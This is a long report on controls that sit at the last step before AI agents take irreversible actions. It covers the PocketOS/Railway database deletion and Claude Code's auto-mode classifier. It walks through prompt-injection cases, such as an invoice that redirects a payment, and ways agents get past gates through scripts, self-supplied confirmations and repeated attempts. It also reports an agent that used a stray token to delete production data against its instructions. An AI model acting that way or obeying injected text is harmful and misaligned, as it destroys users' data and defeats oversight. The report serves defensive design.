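# Controls on AI agents at the last step before an irreversible action

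## What a commit point is, and where else a control can sit

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser, an email account or a payment service. Because these tools can move money or delete files, people who deploy agents add controls. Some controls work inside the model, through training or instructions that lead it to decline harmful tasks. Others scan the text the model produces. An action's commit point is the step after which its effect is durable or visible to others and nobody can simply withdraw it. A gate is a control outside the model that can allow, hold or block the action at that point. Computer security specialists worked out the requirements for such a control in the early 1970s, and about a decade later database researchers were writing about what makes an action final.

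### The agent loop and the commit point

A language model on its own produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a developer turns it into an agent by giving it a list of tools and the input format for each. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run one tool with given arguments. Ordinary software runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then makes another call or gives a final answer. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which may repeat it hundreds of times for a single request. Bolin adds that the main product is often the code the agent has already changed on the user's machine, rather than its final message.

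Suppose that a company asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The run might go like this:

1. The agent reads the invoice with a file tool.
2. It looks up the supplier in the company's records.
3. It prepares a transfer, with an amount, an account number and a reference.
4. It calls the payment tool, and the bank carries out the transfer.

The first two steps change nothing, and the third leaves a draft that anyone in the office can delete. Only the fourth moves money. Even then, the model only outputs a transfer request, which software must always process before the payment is made, and a gate can be placed in that software.

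The term "commit" comes from databases. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, took the idea from contract law, where parties can negotiate until a signature or handshake binds them. A database transaction either commits, and its effects survive, or aborts and leaves no trace. Once committed, it can only be corrected by another transaction, as when an employer who has underpaid someone pays the difference. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to agents, where an effect commits when it becomes durable or externally visible and the system can no longer roll it back automatically. An edited file commits when it moves from a scratch copy into the real workspace, and a message commits when it is sent to its recipient.

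The commit point is the last moment at which a control can still prevent an action's effect. A control that acts early can prevent any damage, but it has little evidence because the agent has not yet decided what to do. A later control has more evidence. One that acts after the commit point may have all the evidence, but it can no longer prevent the effect.

### What can be undone, what can only be compensated for, and what can be neither

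Some commits matter more than others. Gray distinguished "protected" actions, which a database can undo, from "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, which it cannot. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes breaking long jobs into a series of smaller transactions. If the series stops partway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) apply this scheme to agents. Leaving aside read-only actions, they call an action reversible if a second action can return the world exactly to its earlier state. Creating a file is reversible because the file can be deleted. An action is compensable if it cannot be exactly undone but a further action can bring about an acceptable state. For example, the agent can cancel a booked ticket for a fee or follow a mistaken email with a correction. An action is irreversible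 if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. Their central claim is that a better model does not help here, because better planning cannot recall a delivered email. Changing the tools would help, for instance by delaying the irreversible step.

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. This ratio is a poor guide to risk, because an agent with nine harmless tools and one payment tool scores 0.9 no matter how often or how much it pays.

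Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define undoing more strictly. They say exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and someone who already has the authority to restore it without another person's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A leaked password fails this last condition even if the company has a backup, because restoring its files doesn't change what the reader knows. The invoice payment meets the first condition, since the company knows its old balance, but fails the other two because the company cannot pull the money back by itself and someone else now has it.

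A refund is the usual example of compensation, but it depends on the other party. An honest supplier who has been paid twice will return the money and a thief will not, so whether a payment made with the same tool can be reversed depends on who holds the receiving account. Waghmare and Sufi add that a refund does not by itself show that all the consequences are bounded. A payment can also disclose information. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reproduces a standard test case in which an attacker tries to get the agent to send a one-cent transfer whose reference line contains a private detail about the user. A limit on amounts would let the transfer through, and the disclosure could not be undone.

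Undoing an action can itself do harm, even when it looks simple. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file wiped out edits that someone else had made after the agent's change. Dropping a table the agent had added to a database could also erase a row entered since, while leaving the database looking just as it had at the start.

Someone therefore has to decide which class each action belongs in, and this takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools and put 115 of them in the most severe class. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. Cautious classification also leads to more approval requests. They replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack through a gate that requires approval for any action whose effects can't be exactly undone.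 The gate would have required approval 1,904 times, or about three times for every two runs.

Few systems offer a way to roll back an action that wasn't stopped in time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it coded expose any rollback mechanism.

### The invoice with a hidden instruction

The invoice becomes dangerous once it contains a prompt injection, which is text written to redirect the agent from the user's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to how language models work. A database engine can keep commands separate from the data it stores, but a language model receives the user's request and the invoice as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in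 boundary between the two. He doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness, and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do.

*A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents at run time, describes an attack in which an instruction hidden in a legitimate-looking invoice causes the assistant to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) separates attacks of this kind, which alter one argument of a call that the user did want, from attacks that make the agent use a different tool. The invoice attack is harder to spot because the user asked for a payment and the agent uses the payment tool to send the right amount, but to the wrong account.

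**Refusal in the model.** The model decides with the whole conversation in view, including the user's request and the full text of the invoice, so it may well notice instructions that don't belong in a bill. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) records a test in which a model equipped with the paper's defence recognised a message embedded in a doctored bill as an attempted injection and turned back to the user. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most of the attacks on ChatGPT that the company knows of fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse. But the same article describes a 2025 attack, written to resemble routine office email, that worked half the time in testing. The model also has no independent source for the right account number unless it looks one up. If the invoice gives a plausible reason for the change, the model must judge whether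 the document is deceptive, often without the context it would need.

Stern instructions do not remove the difficulty. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of command-line agent security, points out that a rule in the prompt reaches the model through the same input as the untrusted text it is supposed to control, so that text can override the rule.

**An output filter** checks the text or data that a model produces for forbidden content, such as passwords, customer records or abusive language. Here it receives a supplier's name, an amount and an account number, all of which belong in a payment request, so it lets the request pass. Filters are better at catching a secret leaked in its original form, but Chen and colleagues note that they become fragile once the agent has summarised or encoded the secret.

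**A gate at the commit point.** A gate on the payment tool receives the tool call and any records its designer has connected to it. If those records include a list of approved payees and their account numbers, the gate blocks the transfer because the attacker's number is not on the list. It doesn't need to read the invoice or detect the injection. However persuasive the hidden text is, it doesn't affect the result because it is not part of the comparison. OpenAI gives the analogy of a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to sometimes deceive the worker, so a separate system caps the refund amount.

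An attack can get past the gate if the agent can also update supplier records and the payee list draws on those records. The agent reads the invoice, follows the hidden instruction to change the supplier's account number, prepares the transfer, and then tries to pay. The gate checks the account number against the list as designed, but it allows the payment because the attack changed the list two steps earlier.

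The sign of fraud is that the new number came from the invoice. That fact is part of the payment's lineage, the record of which earlier data influenced a later action, and a gate that receives only the final call does not have it. (Chen and colleagues state formally that a control cannot distinguish between two histories if what it observes is identical in both.) Refusal was most likely to work when the model read the invoice. It is the only one of the three controls with access to the invoice text, and also the only one that the text can manipulate.

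The company can repair the gate by keeping the list outside the agent's credential scope, the resources and operations that its keys permit. *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, has a similar rule that the agent may propose calls but may not change the policy, register trusted values or issue approvals. But suppliers sometimes change banks, so somebody has to be able to edit the list. Changing an account number then needs its own gate, such as the human confirmation for bank details that *A2AS* suggests.

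### Anderson's reference monitor

The doctored payee list is a new instance of an old problem. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force considered how users with different security clearances could share one computer when some of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel's report, based its answer on the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can take the form of a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells.

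Anderson set three requirements for a mechanism that implements the idea:

- It must always be invoked. This is complete mediation, the requirement that every route to a protected operation passes through the check.
- It must be tamperproof, since otherwise an attacker can simply change the check.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works.

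The payee gate is small enough to test thoroughly because comparing an account number with a list takes only a few lines of code, whereas nobody can exhaustively test a second language model that judges payments. The gate stopped being tamper-proof as soon as the agent could edit the list, because the list is as much a part of the mechanism as the code that reads it.

Complete mediation is harder, as Anderson's example shows. On the Honeywell 635 computer, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off. The operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify, so treating it as the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem.

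In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) thought that a system that only answered database queries could be made reasonably safe on the machines of the time, provided that its users could do no general programming. A hostile user who can write programs can use the computer itself to get around its controls. An agent whose only tools are a supplier lookup and a payment form is like the database user, but a shell lets it write programs. If it can also reach a key for the bank's payment service, it can write a script that requests the transfer directly, and the gate on the payment tool never runs.

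In *KAIROS* (2026), Hempel, Loose and colleagues argue that for gates on an agent's declared tools, complete mediation is only an assumption about how the system is set up. Three designs support this. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a gate that meets all three of Anderson's requirements, but it meets the first under a deployment model in which no other path to the tools exists. *Agenra* has a core with machine-checked proofs, but its boundary does not isolate arbitrary Python code. In Codex, as Bolin described it in January 2026, the sandbox covered the built-in shell tool, but tools from outside servers had to enforce their own limits.

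One response is to move the check down to a level that all code must pass through. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, so that it can block a harmful operation inside a script while the rest of the script continues. The drawback is that system calls reveal less about what an action means. A payment call names a payee and an amount, but a system call may show only that some process is sending data to some address. *Tether* (2026) also works from system calls. Because nobody can in general reconstruct exactly where a program's data went, it errs toward overestimating where the data could have gone.

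KAIROS runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine, and a monitor checks all file and network traffic that leaves it, regardless of what produced the traffic. When the written policy cannot settle a case, KAIROS holds the effect back until a language model or a person decides, before anything becomes irreversible, and lets the agent continue where it can in the meantime. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, this cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, about as many as the 82.7% it completed undefended. With a stricter version that refused everything the policy could not approve, it completed only 42.7%. KAIROS firmly guarantees only that nothing leaves without passing the monitor. Whether the monitor releases the right things depends on the policy and on the model or person who decides the held cases.

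For payments, a simpler remedy is to keep the key away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks each request and performs the operation itself. If the agent cannot reach another copy of the key, the bank will accept payment orders only from the intermediary, whatever script the agent writes. This protects only the operations that need the key. Zhou and Zhang stress that a single action by an agent can set off effects in several tools and outside services, and that permission at one of these boundaries does not carry over to the next. An agent with the right to read the supplier's contract does not have the right to send it to anyone, but the payment gate cannot stop it from doing so.

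## Deleting a database: PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. It kept its production data, the live records its customers worked from, with the hosting company Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted that data with a single valid request. The incident involved no attacker and no prompt injection.

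### What the founder and the hosting company reported

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its files. This required an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program's requests to Railway. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could do anything else.

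The agent then sent Railway a single volumeDelete request with the token and the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That explanation fits the request, but it is weak evidence of the cause because models reconstruct their reasons afterward. The agent made the deletion despite written instructions against destructive commands.

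The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning renters arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April.

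In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which matches Crane's on the request, the token and the fact that no one ordered the deletion. But Crane wrote that every Railway token is effectively unlimited. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice of scope obvious.

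They also disagree about the backups. Crane concluded that the backups had been deleted along with the volume, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. He does not specify which copy the recovery used. Customers had little reason to count on a backup copy. In *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer that the company kept no automatic snapshots or backups of volumes.

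### The delay that covered only one route

Railway already protected volumes deleted through its web dashboard by waiting 48 hours before destroying the data, and the owner could cancel during that time. But the volumeDelete request destroyed the data immediately. Railway's *Public API* explains that the dashboard runs on the same API that customers' programs use. The protection therefore depended on which of two requests a caller sent, which is incomplete mediation in Anderson's terms.

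Railway documented volumeDelete for customers, though Abdelwahab calls it a legacy endpoint. In *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, Railway warns that it permanently deletes the volume and all its data. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that, while trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes, they had used volumeDelete on the wrong one, which held production data. A Railway employee answered that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". Railway's chief executive replied "That 1000% shouldn't be possible" when Crane reported the same kind of loss.

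Railway's API received the name of an operation, a volume identifier and a valid token with authority over the whole account. Railway's records could have added details such as which environment the volume belonged to and whether a running service was using it, and Crane wanted a warning based on those facts. But nothing in the request showed that the caller was an agent, that its task concerned staging, or that Crane had made the token for managing domains, so the API treated it like a request from any deployment script.

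Unlike a gate that checked whether this deletion was intended, a 48-hour delay would not have required any of the missing facts. Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes, long before the delay would have ended.

The dashboard had other protections that did not apply to API tokens. Destructive changes there required an administrator, who also had to pass two-factor authentication if it was switched on. In January 2026 Railway's *Changelog #0273* (2026) announced that administrators could make two-factor authentication compulsory for everyone in a workspace, and that API tokens would keep working as before. The exemption is reasonable because an unattended script cannot answer a prompt on someone's phone, but it also meant that the strictest login rules did not apply to any person or program holding a token.

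### How Railway holds a deletion and cancels it

Railway had described its delay before the incident. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, sets out the steps:

1. The dashboard submits a set of changes, and the server checks the user's access, administrator status and, where required, two-factor code.
2. The server starts a job in Temporal, a system that records the progress of long-running jobs so that they survive crashes. The job marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
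3. The job waits until the time runs out or a signal arrives.
4. If the signal is a cancellation, the job clears the deletion time, restores the volume and stops.
5. If nobody cancels, another job detaches the volume and instructs the machine that stores it to destroy the data.

The commit point is now step 5, two days after the click. Until then, the system has only marked the data as deleted, which programmers call soft deletion.

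If the waiting job fails, the code clears the deletion time and the data survives. But the function that starts the job deletes the volume immediately if the caller hasn't asked for a delay, or if the user or the identifier of the change set is missing. This is a bad default for a gate, whether or not the PocketOS request ran through this function, because requests with missing information lose the protection of the delay. It would be safer to delay every deletion unless an authorised person explicitly asks for an immediate one.

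Cancelling a deletion is simple for anyone who knows where to look. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026), a customer who had deleted the wrong volume tried to reattach it to a service and could not read it. Railway replied that a volume awaiting deletion is frozen, and that the way to restore it is through the link emailed to the workspace's administrators. So soft deletion protects the data, but the service that depends on it may be down until an administrator uses that link.

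### What Railway changed

Within days Railway applied the 48-hour delay to volumeDelete, and on 1 May Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced the change. The delay seems to apply however a volume is deleted. In August alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, complained that an unwanted volume remained after attempts to delete it through the API, the command-line program and the dashboard. Railway's automated support replied that one of the attempts had worked and that the volume was in its 48-hour window. It added that even staff could not shorten the window, which matters because a delay restrains an agent only if the agent cannot end it early.

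Railway also began to delay the deletion of a volume's backups. According to a May reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, this grace period covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones, although wiping does the owner the same damage. Railway's *Backups* still lists the caveat that wiping a volume deletes all backups.

A program with the database password can delete records from inside the database, bypassing the hosting company's controls. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported in July that Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.6, had also destroyed a database after confusing a production environment with a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

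**Tokens** changed less. Railway promised to make the token page clearer and now advises callers to choose the narrowest token that will do the job. Customers can create three kinds:

| Token | What it reaches |
| --- | --- |
| Account | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace |
| Workspace | Everything in one workspace |
| Project | One environment in one project |

A Railway token created without selecting a workspace is the broadest kind. A customer had already called this design slightly unintuitive in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*. A project token for the staging environment could not have affected PocketOS's production volume. But Crane's token was for managing domains, and if those were production domains, the narrowest token that would work was one for the production environment. Railway's documentation describes no way to let such a token change domains but not delete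 volumes.

The two accounts disagree because Railway's tokens limit where the holder can act, while Crane wanted a limit on what the holder could do. In August, dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token to give to an agent. The accepted answer was that Railway still had none. It recommended written instructions, which PocketOS had also relied on, telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive.

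Workspace tokens also bypass a newer control, described in Railway's *Access groups*, that limits which projects each member of a workspace can open. A workspace token belongs to no member, so it gives access to every project, and Railway tells customers to treat it like administrator access.

Another approach is to give agents a more restricted way to use Railway. *Better Rails for Agents*, by De Arkland, describes a Railway server that offers agents a short list of tools. The user chooses in a browser which projects the agent may access, and no token needs to be stored in a file. Railway was promoting this server the day before the PocketOS incident. The server would not have prevented the deletion by itself, because the agent would still have had a shell and a readable file containing an account-wide token.

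Railway also recommends **staged changes**, which the dashboard had before April. They collect modifications and show them as a diff, a comparison of the system before and after, and nothing takes effect until someone deploys them. This suits the mistake at PocketOS because a diff can show that a production database is about to be deleted, which is not apparent from a volume identifier. Railway's own agent puts destructive operations into such a diff for the user to review. However, the server that De Arkland describes also has a tool that lets an agent deploy the staged changes. Railway marks this tool as destructive and relies on the user's client software to ask for approval.

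### Who answers the confirmation

Crane's first demand was a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggested typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. Typing the name would not meet this demand, because an agent that can list the volumes can copy the name.

Railway's tools contain several confirmations of this weak kind. Version 5.6.1 of the command-line program asks the user to confirm before deleting a volume. An option skips the question, and when nobody is at the terminal, the error message names that option. Scripts need the option, but agents read error messages and act on them, so they may use it too. According to Railway's documentation, a version of the agent server that runs on the user's own machine returns a preview of a destructive action and proceeds once the caller repeats the request with a confirmation value, which the agent can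 supply itself.

The preview may still help. If it names the production environment, a model that had guessed "staging" could notice the mistake and stop. But this control still relies on the model to refuse, though with better information, and a model that is confident in its plan will confirm the action.

A confirmation can stop an agent only if it comes from someone other than the agent, through a channel the agent cannot use, such as a two-factor code on a person's phone. In version 5.6.1, the command-line program checks the code and then sends a deletion request containing only the volume's identifier. Unless the server also enforces the check, it applies only to callers who use that program.

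According to Railway's command reference, the command for deleting a file inside a volume will not run for an AI agent, but the command for deleting the whole volume has no such rule. The stricter rule for the smaller deletion makes sense because a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours, while the reference mentions no such period for a deleted file. The rule depends on recognising that the caller is an agent, which the API had no means of doing in April.

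### When a delay works better than approval

A confirmation step won't catch a mistake that the approver shares. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April thought it was the right one, and would probably have confirmed the deletion if asked. A delay would have helped because the mistake became apparent afterwards, when the data was missing.

Delaying a deletion also takes less of people's attention than requiring approval for it. An approval gate as cautious as Waghmare and Sufi's interrupts people even in harmless runs, and people who get frequent approval requests tend to stop reading them. With soft deletion, nobody has to do anything if the deletion was intended.

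The delay works because the owner loses the use of the data while it still exists, and people quickly notice when a production database is missing. An archive that someone opens once a quarter could be permanently deleted long before anyone looked for it, with the email to administrators as the only warning. A 48-hour window that opens on a Friday afternoon also closes on Sunday afternoon, possibly before anyone returns to work. Rarely used data needs a longer delay, someone else's approval, or a backup that the same credential cannot delete.

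The delay also has drawbacks. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer, meirelon, reports receiving a message that a volume had been deleted, seeing it still listed, and trying several other ways to remove it before learning that the deletion was pending. meirelon pointed out that, with a message such as "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", they would have stopped after the first attempt. An agent given the same misleading message might also keep trying other methods, some of which could do real damage. The fixed delay is also inconvenient for anyone with a good reason to destroy data quickly.

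Soft deletion is effective because people can notice that data is missing while it can still be restored. Holding a payment or an outgoing message gives no similar warning. While a fraudulent transfer is pending, the company still has its money and the supplier may not yet expect to be paid, so nothing looks wrong and two days could pass without anyone examining it. The delay is useful if a person or an automatic check inspects the payment or message during that time, but it can't help after release.

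Data can be disclosed without any deletion or transfer that a control could delay. On 20 and 21 October 2026 an intruder broke into Railway's systems. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intruder obtained and decrypted stored customer settings from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Such settings often contain passwords and keys. Keeping the originals for another 48 hours would not have helped, because the intruder had already read them. Railway invalidated the API and project tokens created before the attack and asked AI providers to revoke exposed keys, according to *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026). Customers had to replace their other credentials themselves.

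## Running a command: human approval and automatic review in Claude Code

A coding agent does much of its work through the shell, where a single command can delete a directory, publish a file or change a production server. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were originally responsible for checking commands before they ran. During 2026 Anthropic moved this task to a second language model, and it has published error rates for both the users and the model.

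### Approval by a person

Claude Code at first required approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A developer who reads each request carefully can make a well-informed decision, because they know what they asked for and which database is live, and they can open a script before letting it run. But they may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

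In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who must approve too often stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people read some of what Claude Code shows them. But a user may reject a harmless plan because it misunderstands the feature they want, so we can't infer from the 39% how many commands users should reject.

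Users' settings are better evidence. An allow-rule is a pattern of commands that Claude Code may run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one for the shell. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to automatic review was no review.

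### How auto mode sorts and judges actions

Auto mode, which Anthropic released as a preview in March 2026, replaces the person with a classifier, a language model that receives a proposed action and allows or blocks it. Anthropic tuned it mainly to catch two kinds of error, both of which were made by the agent that deleted PocketOS's data. In the first, an overeager agent understands the goal but takes a step the user would not approve, such as using a credential it found. In the second, the agent misjudges what a command will affect.

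Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that only read, such as opening or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match the user's own allow-rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project directory go ahead, because version control keeps earlier versions and developers can review the changes later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the starting of further agents.

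Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules because they would let most dangerous commands skip the third tier. Narrower rules, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests, still apply. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a narrow rule can still let a destructive argument through, and it offers a setting that sends almost every shell command to the classifier. By default, auto mode gives up some of Anderson's complete mediation to save time.

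The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage receives the same input with an instruction to reason carefully, and its decision is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

Both stages apply written rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, disabling security measures or bypassing someone's review. In the current version some rules are absolute, mainly the one against sending data outside the organisation. The user can override the others, but only by describing the specific action. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. According to Anthropic, even "you can force-push" is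 not enough, because it doesn't name the branch.

Anthropic can also run the review on its servers. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. Railway's deletion function lacked this kind of safe default.

### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote because the reasoning that led the agent to a bad decision could also persuade the classifier. It removes the results of tool calls because prompt injections arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation", and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier receives the tool call to send the passwords, which the user never asked for, but not the file.

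The hidden text can't reach the classifier, just as it can't reach the payee gate, but the classifier has no list to check and must infer what the user wanted from a few messages. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier performed worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's text and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

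Removing tool results also removes most of the record of how the agent arrived at an action. If a user says "cancel my job", the agent may list the jobs on a shared cluster and pick the closest match. The classifier receives the chosen job's identifier without the list it came from, so it cannot distinguish an identifier the agent found from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injection.

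The classifier also does not receive the contents of existing files. It can examine a script that the agent has just written, because writing a file is a tool call, but not one that was already in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to remove old build files and compile the program again. The agent proposes the standard command, "make clean" followed by "make". A separate file of instructions in the project determines what this deletes, so the same command removes only the build files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

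Anthropic has since filled some gaps by having Claude Code gather facts itself. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether a repository about to receive code is public. These checks give the classifier evidence about a command's consequences without exposing it to arbitrary text.

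The classifier now also reads CLAUDE.md, the agent's file of standing instructions, so a developer can write "never force push" once and have both follow it. This addition is less cautious because the file can come from the project itself. Anthropic doesn't let auto mode read its own rules from project settings, because a downloaded project could then supply exceptions for itself.

A separate probe scans tool results for injections before the agent reads them. When it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's input. The warning helps the agent refuse, but the probe does not block anything.

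### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After a mistaken block, the agent therefore usually needs one retry. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval.

An unattended run has no user to ask, so in March Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. Claude Code now still blocks the action but lets the agent continue. An unattended agent can therefore keep trying commands after reaching the limit, and the classifier could make a mistake on each attempt.

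### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions before releasing it. The first contained real tool calls by its employees, and the second contained real actions that employees had rejected or that someone had flagged afterwards. Anthropic generated the third, which consisted of attempts to send sensitive data outside.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
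| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it reduces false positives but adds false negatives. Without it, auto mode would have blocked about one harmless call in twelve, but adding it more than doubled the number of the real overeager actions that the classifier let through.

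Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. The classifier missed about 9 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to catch as well.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. In others, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

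A list of forbidden commands would not solve this problem, because the same force-push can be fine in one session and harmful in another, depending on what the user meant. The user may not have thought about force-pushing at all. Asking them would resolve the question, but auto mode is designed to avoid asking.

The 17% applies to one attempt at one action. If an agent made three attempts, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The true figure should be lower, because real attempts resemble one another and a classifier that has blocked the first will probably block the next. The figure will still be above 17% for an agent that keeps trying different approaches.

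### How many blocks are justified

A false-positive rate of 0.4% sounds as if almost every block must be correct. Whether that is so depends on the base rate, the share of all calls that are dangerous. Suppose that an agent makes 10,000 calls and 10 of them are dangerous. With Anthropic's March figures:

- The classifier blocks 83% of the 10 dangerous calls, or about 8, and lets about 2 through.
- It blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, or about 40.

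It blocks about 48 calls in all, and only 8 of those blocks, or 17%, are justified. (That this equals the false-negative rate is a coincidence.) The result changes a great deal with the base rate:

| Dangerous calls in 10,000 | Dangerous calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

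The figure of 10 dangerous calls in 10,000 is only an illustration, because nobody has published the true rate. But if dangerous calls are anywhere near that rare, most blocks are false alarms. That is tolerable when the agent simply tries another way, but less so if every block goes to a person, who would soon learn that most alarms are false and start approving by habit. The first stage alone would be far worse, with about 850 false alarms for 9 justified blocks.

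The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a gate prevents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier was useful. It may have been, but at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one block.

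### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They did coding work in a test environment, approving Claude Code's requests as they went. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. In each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

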